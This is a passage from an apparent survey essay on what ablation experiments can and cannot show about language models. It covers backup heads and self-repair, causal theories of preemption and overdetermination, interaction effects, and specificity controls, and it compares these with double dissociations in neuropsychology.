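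Whether compensation was there before the damage affects which measure best describes the intact model. In the toy example, A contributes 2λ to the right answer's lead and R contributes 0.2 − 0.6λ. Mean ablation of A reduces the lead from 1.6 to 0.2, so the total effect is −1.4, while A's direct effect is −2.0. Both effects would be the same if R were replaced by a switch that adds −0.4 until A's signal is nearly gone and 0.2 after that.

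Weakening A's signal by a tenth distinguishes the two cases. The lead falls by 0.14 if R responds in proportion, and by 0.20 if R is a switch that hasn't flipped yet. If R responds in proportion, the total effect correctly describes how much the intact model's answer depends on A, and the direct effect overstates it. If R is a switch, the direct effect is the better description, because the ablation triggers a response that plays no part in normal operation.

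Uneven doses may also explain some of the disagreement between prompts and between studies. In the John-and-Mary task, mean ablation of head 9.6 gave a dose outside the range −1 to +1 on 40% of the pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. In the true-or-false task, doses were as large as 5.1 on some pairs where the core's two outputs were close together. Rushing and Nanda concluded from the variation between tokens that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Part of that variation could come from uneven doses, but nobody has tested this on general text, where a token has no obvious partner to use in calculating a dose.

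Removing A causes a drop of 1.4 logits whether R is a switch or a counterweight, and in both cases the drop is smaller than A's own contribution. Freezing R at its normal output doesn't distinguish them either, since the drop grows to 2.0 in both cases. Freezing experiments such as those of Gong and Gupta and their colleagues therefore show how much a response reduces the drop, but not whether the response was already happening before the damage. To find that out, a researcher has to weaken the component in steps and check single prompts as well as the average.

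## If the score barely drops, is the removed part unimportant?

The removed component may still be important, because other components can cover for it and keep the score unchanged. The more often this happens, the weaker a null result is as evidence that a component is unimportant. Suppose that half of a model's components matter for a task, and that ablating an unimportant one leaves the score unchanged 95% of the time. If ablating an important one leaves it unchanged only 5% of the time, a component with a null result is 95% likely to be unimportant. If compensation raises that 5% to 60%, the probability is only 61%, not much better than the 50% before the experiment. These numbers are invented, but the compensation found among late attention heads suggests that 5% is too low for those heads.

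A null result shows that the component wasn't necessary under the conditions tested, but it may still have played a part in the intact network.

### Causes that make no difference

Philosophers have long discussed causes whose absence would have changed nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their work to neural networks. Most ablation studies rely on a counterfactual test of causation that goes back to David Hume and that David Lewis made precise in 1973. Lewis held that an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. An ablation tests the second half of this condition. Lewis treated such dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary, and also counted C as a cause if a chain of dependences linked it to E.

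One kind of difficult case is overdetermination, in which two causes are each enough to produce the effect. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either child hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so the breaking depends on neither throw. The other kind is preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw is plainly the cause, yet the bottle would have broken without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of his theory.

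Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) deals with preemption by holding some other facts at their actual values during the test. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails this test because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whichever facts we hold fixed. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) notes that if we hold nothing fixed, the definition reduces to the "but for" test used in law.

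When both rocks hit together, neither throw passes Halpern's test alone, but removing both saves the bottle, so the two throws together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition counted each throw as a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started. If the arsonist hadn't dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the match.

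Holding a fact at its actual value corresponds to freezing a network component at its normal output, and supposing a contingency corresponds to ablating one component before testing another. Removing the name-mover heads lowers GPT-2 small's score on the John-and-Mary task (IOI) only a little, but the score drops more when researchers freeze the backup heads. The name movers therefore help cause the answer by Halpern's standard.

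Unequal contributions are harder to judge. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. Under Halpern's modified definition, Jane is not a cause of Bob's death if Julie could have given him nothing, because changing Julie's dose alone would save him. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Bob survives only when both women act differently, so Jane becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason for Jane's status to depend on Julie's options, and prefers to ask whether each of them contributed. The same problem arises in joint ablations, where the replacement value determines what a component "could have done". Choosing a different value for one head can change whether another counts as a cause.

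Mueller treats backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and argues that ablation would find the main component but not its backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because if it fully compensates, ablating either component alone leaves the score unchanged and ablation finds neither.

Mueller also argues against accepting a few missed components to keep the search manageable. If networks store some kinds of ability more redundantly than others, ablation will more often miss the components behind the more redundantly stored abilities, so the resulting picture of the network will be biased as well as incomplete.

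### The arithmetic of removing two parts

Let d(A) and d(B) be the drops in score from ablating A and B separately, and d(A, B) the drop from ablating them together. Then

interaction = d(A, B) − d(A) − d(B).

| Arrangement | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND: the task needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER: the contributions add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

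In the OR arrangement, each part looks irrelevant until the other is removed, whereas in the AND arrangement, removing either part does all the damage that removing both would do.

The pattern also depends on the score used. Suppose A and B each add 2 logits to the right answer's lead and the rest of the model subtracts 1, for a lead of 3. Ablating either leaves a lead of 1, and ablating both leaves −1. Measured in logits, the drops are 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction is 0. On a test that only counts right answers, the drops are 0, 0 and 1, which is the OR pattern. If the rest of the model subtracts 3 instead, while A and B still add 2 each, the lead starts at 1 and either ablation makes the answer wrong, which is the AND pattern.

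In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and noted that when several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add. Each component then makes a measurable difference and can be found. But that difference appears in the logits, and may not show up in a benchmark that reports the percentage of right answers.

The sign of the interaction also matters, because researchers use the word "redundancy" for opposite results. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated internal features of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating two features from the same biological pathway had about 0.74 times the summed effect of ablating each alone, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. Kendiukhov takes this as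 evidence that the features carry redundant copies of the same information. However, ratios below 1 mean a negative interaction, as in the AND arrangement. If the features were interchangeable copies, ablating one should do almost nothing, so ablating all of them should have a much larger effect than the sum. The results fit better with features that feed a shared computation, which the first ablation already disrupts, or with later features that can change only so much.

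### Why corrupting and restoring find different parts

Mueller recommends supplementing ablation with the reverse intervention: activating a component where it would normally be inactive and checking whether the behaviour appears. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out which connections each kind of intervention can find. Corrupting a connection here means replacing its normal value with one from an altered prompt (counterfactual ablation). Restoring a connection means putting its normal value back while the model runs on the altered prompt.

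| Arrangement | Corrupt one part | Restore one part |
|---|---|---|
| OR | no change | behaviour returns |
| AND | behaviour fails | no change |
| ADDER | partial loss | partial recovery |

Heimersheim and Nanda described this asymmetry with two imaginary circuits. Chen and colleagues show how it affects automatic circuit searches, most of which only corrupt activations. A greedy search tests connections one by one and permanently removes any that seem unnecessary. In an OR arrangement, it removes the first part it tests. The other part then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. Which part ends up in the circuit therefore depends on the search order. Methods that estimate importance from gradients, without removing anything as they go, miss both parts.

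A circuit with only one part of each OR arrangement can still be faithful, because one part is enough, but it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it responds as the full model does when the same components are removed from both. Chen and colleagues use a simpler test, in which they remove the circuit from the model and check whether the task fails. If the circuit omits one part of an OR arrangement, that part stays in the model, and the model can still do the task. However, the smallest circuit that passes this test includes only one part of each AND arrangement, because removing one part is enough to break it. Neither faithfulness nor the removal test alone guarantees a full list of the parts involved.

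Chen and colleagues therefore combined corrupting with restoring and tried this on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the circuits found this way harmed the model more than removing circuits with the same number of connections found by corrupting alone. The circuits found by the combined method also varied less between random seeds. Both kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so faithfulness, the usual measure of a circuit's quality, would not have revealed the difference.

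The combination also allowed them to label a connection OR if only restoring found it, AND if only corrupting found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component on the IOI task. Removing one OR connection had little effect, which is close to what the label means. The other results are more informative, because the labels didn't come from removing pairs. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, and removing two ADDER connections did considerably more. AND connections into a component typically came from heads with different functions in Wang and colleagues' account of the task, while OR connections came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, as one would expect if OR connections were interchangeable.

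We don't yet know how common OR arrangements are. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of all three kinds, whereas methods that optimise a whole circuit at once found mostly ADDER connections. The labels also depend on the two circuits being similar in size. If the circuit found by restoring is much larger than the one found by corrupting, some ADDER connections get labelled OR. We therefore can't use these counts to work out what share of null results comes from redundancy.

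### A part's own effect and its interactions

Real components rarely fit one of the three arrangements exactly. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for the gap between corrupting and restoring. Let Y be the model's score, such as the right name's lead. Its first argument below is the state of the rest of the model and its second is the state of the component:

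removal effect = Y(normal, normal) − Y(normal, corrupted)

restoration effect = Y(corrupted, normal) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

removal effect = restoration effect + interaction.

The restoration effect is what the component achieves by itself when the rest of the model is processing the altered prompt. The interaction is the extra effect, positive or negative, that it has because the rest of the model is processing the normal one. A single ablation measures the sum of the two. (The interaction here is −1 for an OR arrangement and +1 for an AND arrangement, the reverse of the earlier table, because the formula compares what a part adds instead of what its loss costs.)

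The interaction can be nearly as large as the component's own effect. On IOI prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small with the same heads' outputs on prompts containing three unrelated names. Name-mover head 9.9 had a restoration effect of 2.575 logits, the largest of all 144 heads. Its interaction was −2.281, so its removal effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration but between 15th and 128th by removal.

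Ranking heads by their restoration effects instead would miss other heads. The IOI circuit includes nine heads that help detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. All nine ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one did by restoration. Restoring one of these heads has little effect by itself, because the heads it works with are still processing a prompt in which no name repeats.

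Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction shrinks as the original and altered prompts produce more similar activations, and that it vanishes if the later computation is linear between them. When they changed a single word between singular and plural in a grammar task, the removal and restoration rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On IOI the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the two names, but 0.509 when they used unrelated names, and as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. However, ranking by removal misses some heads when the prompts are closer. With swapped names, it leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. The swapped prompt presumably still contains a repeated name, so the output of a head that detects repetition should change little.

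Ablating larger groups doesn't remove the problem either, because groups interact too. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads account for the difference, because whether they help or harm the model depends on whether the circuit is working. Ablating them lowered the lead by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

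A negative interaction also doesn't show which other components are involved. Removing the name movers hardly changed the removal effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10. These are three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, so one might expect them to matter more once the name movers are gone. The removal effect of head 10.2, whose interaction with the rest of the model was small, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

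Such interactions are largely absent from some of the models researchers use to check their methods. Of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, 99 showed practically no interaction for any component. A search method that does well on those models may still miss backups in a trained model.

### Removing the main components first

If a backup matters only when the main components are gone, we can test for it by removing them and checking again. Gong and colleagues turned this into a method called conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a main set S, such as the three name movers, and then proceeds as follows.

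1. Ablate each remaining head u in the intact model, and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the whole of S and record the output, which becomes the new baseline.
3. Ablate each u in addition to S, and measure the change from this baseline.
4. Subtract the change in step 1 from the change in step 3, and rank the heads by the difference.

The size of a change is the variance of the changes in all the logits, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. The method therefore doesn't need to know which answer is right. In idealised cases the scores look like this:

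| Head u | Effect with S present | Effect with S removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| backup for S | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| head that works only together with S | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| independent contributor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backup looks like the irrelevant head when S is present and like the independent contributor when S is removed, so identifying it requires comparing the two conditions. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effect, so no score computed from these alone can distinguish them.

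They also prove that the change in a head's effect includes all its interactions with S, whether these involve one member of S or several. In GPT-2 small, computing this change takes two measurements for each of the 141 remaining heads, plus one for S alone. Testing each head with each member of S separately would take about twice as many measurements and would still miss interactions among more than two heads.

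The IOI heads, with their known backups, show why such a test is needed. Starting from a lead of 2.57 logits, the ablations gave these drops:

| Ablated | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. If we treat the name movers and the backups as two parts, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, a partial OR arrangement. Random sets of the same size had roughly additive effects. Without the eleven heads, the model still kept about half of its lead and got 71% of the prompts right, so other components must also support the answer.

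Gong and colleagues then checked whether their ranking could recover the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had documented. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so the subtraction accounts for much of the improvement. The AUC fell to about 0.40 when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the ranking evidently depended on which heads were missing and not just on how badly the model was doing.

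The AUC makes the result look more useful for compiling a short list of backups than it is, since only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads. Backups could also be found without removing the name movers. In the intact model, heads whose output strength rose and fell with that of the name movers were likely to be backups, with an AUC of 0.93. The proof about perfectly dormant backups therefore describes an extreme case that these heads don't fit.

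Adding the top eight heads to the name movers gave a more complete circuit. Gong and colleagues measured how much the lead fell when they removed the name movers, first from the full model and then from the circuit. The difference between the two falls was 0.47 logits for a circuit without the backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.24 after adding the eight heads. Adding eight random heads left the difference at 0.50.

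The evidence is weaker beyond IOI's documented backups. Gong and colleagues tested four kinds of main set, each in three versions, and compared how much each head grew with how much it repaired. They measured repair by freezing the head after removing the main set. The mean rank correlation was 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). It was 0.030 for heads that detect duplicate tokens, 0.193 for induction heads, and only 0.204 for the name movers. The method therefore separates the documented backups from other heads much better than it predicts how much each head repairs.

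In eight other models, the method chose ten more heads to remove, with induction heads as the main set. Removing these ten always did more damage than removing ten random heads. But a gradient method that uses only the intact model did slightly better on average, choosing heads that caused 6.9 times the damage of random ones, compared with 6.7 times for the first method. These experiments therefore don't show that one has to remove the main set first.

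The method also requires a main set, and the name movers are hard to find by single ablations because even removing them all together lowers the score so little. Wang and colleagues found them by their direct effects. The set doesn't have to be perfect, since one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

### What no search can rule out

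One component can determine what another does without changing the network's final answer, and joint ablation needn't reveal this. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have been safe anyway.

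Mueller studied a circuit for continuing numbered lists that other researchers had found in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The circuit contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the model computes this feature. The original search had kept only components that affected the output. Mueller repeated it with the feature's activity as the target and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Some of these were missing from the original circuit. To learn how a model builds a representation, researchers therefore need to measure effects on that representation as well as on the score.

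Redundancy among more than two parts is even harder to detect. If any one of three components is enough, only ablating all three lowers the score. Conditional co-ablation also fails here if the main set contains just one of the three, because removing a second still doesn't lower the score. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples of heads in GPT-2 small, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for all interactions, and that such a search is intractable for current models.

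Even that search would cover only heads, on the chosen prompts and with the chosen replacement values. The missing partner could be an MLP neuron or a direction spread across several components. A researcher can make a null result more convincing by checking that the component also has no direct effect, that restoring it has no effect, and that removing it together with components that do similar work adds no damage. But however many combinations the researcher tests, removing the component might still matter in an untested one, and a single such case would show that the component can contribute.

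## If the score drops sharply, does the removed part serve that ability in particular?

A sharp drop is good evidence that the removed part affected the score, but weaker evidence that the part serves the tested ability in particular, because there are at least three other possible explanations. The network may have lost so much capacity that it does everything worse. The removed part may do work that every task depends on. Or the replacement value may have put later components into states that never arose in training, causing them to fail (the off-distribution objection). A different control tests each explanation.

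| Other explanation | Control | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capacity | Ablate random parts of the same number and type | The random ablation does much less harm |
| A part that every task uses | Run other tests, and ablate the parts found for other tasks | Other tests suffer little, and the other ablations do little harm to this one |
| Later parts breaking on unfamiliar input | Repeat the ablation with several replacement values | The drop stays about the same |

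### Removing an equal amount at random

The psychologist Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that damaging one area of a rat's cortex, the area striata, abolished both its habit of telling levels of brightness apart and its habit of running a maze (recounted in Davies 2010, *Double Dissociation*). Damage elsewhere in the cortex spared the brightness habit, but destroying any other area of the same size also abolished the maze habit. The maze habit therefore depended on how much cortex was left, not on the area striata in particular.

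Li and Subramani apply the same reasoning to language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They tested circuits for six tasks in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the John-and-Mary task (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard (ARC).

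For each task they took 1,000 prompts and paired each one with an altered prompt that has a different answer. They then estimated how much each component mattered by multiplying the change in its output between the two prompts by a gradient, which measures how strongly that output affects the right answer's probability. They did this with two methods. EAP-IG averages ordinary gradients over several steps between the two prompts, while RelP uses gradients calculated by modified rules. The highest-scoring 10% of components formed the circuit for that prompt, and the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task. Finally, they set the task circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Their measure of necessity is

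necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

The random set comes from outside the circuit and is meant to have the same number of attention heads and MLP layers. Suppose a model gets 90% of its additions right when intact, 20% without the addition circuit and 65% without the random set. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 70 points, of which 25 could be due to lost capacity alone. Necessity is (65 − 20) / 90 = 0.5.

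Averaged over tasks and models, necessity was 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits but only 0.11 for the RelP circuits, so removing a RelP circuit did little more damage than removing random components. Necessity was low for the logical expressions with both methods, at least partly because some models could hardly do the task before ablation. Gemma 2 2B, for example, got 51% of the expressions right, about what guessing would give, so its score had little room to drop.

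Li and Subramani's component counts also show a limit of the matched control. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition has about 57 components, including all 28 MLP layers. In Gemma 2 2B, it consists of about 24 of the 26 MLP layers. No set outside such a circuit can contain as many MLP layers, and removing a set of mostly single attention heads would probably do less damage. The high necessity of these circuits may therefore reflect how much the models depend on their MLP layers in general.

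### Testing other tasks

A part that every task uses will usually pass the random control, because removing it does more harm than removing an average part. To detect such parts, Li and Subramani ablated the circuits of the other five tasks as well and calculated

specificity gap for task A = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without the other tasks' circuits.

In the invented example, removing the addition circuit lowered the addition score by 70 points. If removing the other tasks' circuits lowered it by 68 points on average, the two drops would differ by only 2 points, even though the addition circuit scored 0.5 for necessity.

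They repeated all this with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They also measured reuse, the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task.

| Circuit made of | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
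| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were similar across prompts but hardly specific to their task. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit harmed performance about as much as removing the task's own. RelP showed a larger gap between the two, but it came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

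Circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 would mean identical circuits and 0 no shared components. Circuits found for the same task with EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the search method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

Circuits for different tasks must overlap somewhat when each contains most of the MLP layers. Removing that many layers may also reduce accuracy to its minimum whichever circuit a researcher picks, making the gap zero whatever else the circuits contain. The result is strong evidence that these particular circuits aren't specific, but weaker evidence that heads and MLP layers are never specific.

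Li and Subramani also ran two experiments on the overlap between circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of these heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. In the second experiment, Li and Subramani divided pairs of circuits into shared components and components found in only one of the two, this time counting only components that appeared for every prompt. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. The components found only in the addition circuit were specific to addition, since removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition but by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the components found only in a task's own circuit harmed other tasks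 about as much as that task, or more.

Earlier researchers often interpreted overlapping circuits as evidence of a shared algorithm. Merullo and colleagues, for example, found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit also belonged to its circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani reply that circuits would also overlap if the shared parts were needed for every task. They found heavy overlap between addition and science questions, which are unlikely to use the same algorithm. They allow that models may generalise well because they reuse general-purpose parts, in which case low specificity would be a property of the model rather than a fault in the search.

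Removing a neuron-level circuit harmed its own task far more than removing another task's circuit did, but the circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given prompt. Neuron-level circuits may be more specific than circuits of whole components partly because removing them takes out less of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, they averaged 2,242 neurons, under 1% of the total, while removing the whole-component circuits found with EAP-IG took out most of the MLP layers. Smaller units are also less likely to combine unrelated functions, though even one neuron can serve many features.

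On the IOI task, a circuit built from what prompts have in common can miss the parts that select the right name. Removing the task's neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe activations using a few active features. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most important features lowered the right name's probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between sentences.

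All of these tasks have short answers, and none requires several steps of reasoning. The models are also small, so larger ones might have circuits that are both stable across prompts and specific to a task.

### Changing the replacement value

The last column of the table gives the specificity gaps under mean ablation. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP, and the circuits were somewhat more specific under mean ablation. The contrast between the two sizes of unit therefore doesn't depend on using zeros. But this agreement doesn't completely rule out breakage, because replacing dozens of components at once with either constant can put the network into an unfamiliar state.

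A very large drop can be a sign that the ablation broke the model. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 1% of a model's parameters that mattered most across English, Chinese and French. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A model with no information could spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 150,000. The lesioned model's perplexity was about 25 times higher, so it must have been giving very low probabilities to the right tokens. Li and Janson would call much of this damage spoofing.

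When Cui and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of parameters within subsets that mattered mainly for one language, the models kept working overall, so the number of parameters removed doesn't by itself explain the collapse after removing the common core. They also measured how well each model's internal activity predicted the brain activity of people listening to a story. The language-specific lesions weakened these predictions selectively for native speakers of the matching language. These lesions come closer to showing what particular parameters are for than removing the common core does, which shows that its parameters matter for nearly everything.

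### Single and double dissociations

Even if removing a part lowers the score on one test and not on another, the part may serve both abilities. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. The knee isn't specific to running, because walking also depends on it but demands less of it. Neuropsychologists call the loss of one ability but not another a single dissociation. For the same reason, a damaged language model might fail a hard reasoning test before it fails an easy grammar test.

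This is why Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed in 1955 that researchers look for a double dissociation, with opposite deficits after damage at two sites. Later researchers also accepted cases where both tasks suffer but to very different degrees. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites two patients with reading disorders caused by brain damage:

| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
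|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

Neither the difficulty of abstract words nor the severity of PW's damage can alone explain the results in the table. If abstract words were harder, both patients should have done worse on them, and if PW's damage were more severe, PW should have done worse on both kinds of word.

The comparison between patients matters as well as the comparison within each patient. Suppose CAV had read 80% of abstract words and 60% of concrete words, while PW had read 20% of abstract words and 40% of concrete words. CAV would still have done better on abstract words and PW on concrete words, but CAV would have done better than PW on both. Bullinaria explains that a single resource can produce this pattern if the two tasks depend on it in different ways, so that how much of the resource is left determines which task is easier.

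The specificity gap compares scores within one column of such a table, where the test stays the same and the ablation changes. Comparing scores within a row shows whether one ablation harms one test more than another. An ablation study should make both comparisons, because the first can mislead if one ablation does more damage overall, and the second can mislead if one test is more sensitive to damage of any kind.

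Teuber wrote that conclusive proof required a double dissociation. Davies argues that a double dissociation instead supports an inference to the best explanation. Separate parts for the two tasks may explain the pattern well, but that explanation has to be compared with others. The inference also relies on what Davies calls the subtractivity assumption, that damage can remove components but not add new ones. An ablated network meets this assumption because its remaining weights don't change and any backup components were there before the ablation.

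Uneven compensation can make a general part look specific. Suppose a head contributes 1 logit to the right answer on each of two tasks. If later components restore 0.9 logits on the first task and 0.1 on the second, ablating the head lowers the right answer's logit by 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second. If the compensation is reversed for another head, the two heads show a double dissociation even though each contributes equally to both tasks. Measuring the heads' direct effects would reveal these equal contributions.

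### Double dissociations without separate modules

A neural network can also produce a double dissociation without this kind of compensation. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined a network that reads words aloud by way of their meanings. Bullinaria describes it as having learned 40 words. One set of hidden units links the letters to 98 units that represent features of meaning, and a second set links those units to the pronunciation. A few "clean-up" units help an imprecise pattern of meaning settle into the pattern for a known word. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract ones.

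Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words. The network relies more on the clean-up units for concrete words, whose meanings are fuller, and more on the direct route for abstract words, whose meanings are sparser. It processes both kinds of word with the same connections, to different degrees, so the usual inference that each kind has its own module would be wrong.

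Plaut describes the network as having no separable components. Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is about what "module" means, since the two damaged sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. That seems right, and it limits what Plaut's example shows. The double dissociation correctly indicated that the two sites do different things, but neither site was reserved for one kind of word.

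Malharin and colleagues explain that random damage to either pathway in the same network could also produce either deficit, although damage to each pathway usually produced a particular one. They found something similar in a simpler network that maps letters directly to meanings. They trained ten versions of it, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the letter-to-meaning connections. Abstract words suffered more on average, but at every level of damage some copies showed a larger deficit for concrete words. A researcher who picked one copy with a larger deficit for abstract words and one with a larger deficit for concrete words would see a double dissociation, even though the same set of connections was damaged in both.

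Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) argues that such cases are the two tails of a bell curve. If so, researchers should report the whole distribution of results from comparable ablations, not only the clearest pair. Bullinaria adds that small networks are especially prone to such accidents because a single unit can greatly affect the output. In simulations with more hidden units, the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only 10 units each, so some of the reversals within a pathway may have been accidents of this kind. Large language models have far more units, but a researcher who tests thousands of single heads or neurons on dozens of tasks will still find some striking pairs by chance.

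Dissociations can still rule out particular theories. Some patients read familiar words well but have trouble with made-up ones, and Chater notes that even this single dissociation is hard to explain with some neural network models of reading. He rejects only the general rule that a double dissociation reveals the structure of the system.

The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied has separate parts, but those parts don't correspond to the tasks. If removing one transistor stops only the game Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the pair meets Teuber's definition, even though both transistors help carry out basic operations that many other programs would also use. Jonas and Kording therefore expect that the pattern wouldn't generalise to other games.

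"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Simpler tests that isolate an operation would help more than adding similar games, which would mainly produce more accidental differences. In a language model, researchers would learn more by separately testing whether an ablation affects reading the numbers, carrying a digit and writing the answer than by comparing an arithmetic benchmark with a history benchmark.

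### Lesioned language models and human patients

Two 2026 studies compare damaged language models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, but their conclusions differ greatly in strength.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. They did this in five models of about a billion parameters each and collected 112,426 outputs. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for up to 21 symptoms taken from a clinical test, such as unclear meaning or repeated phrases.

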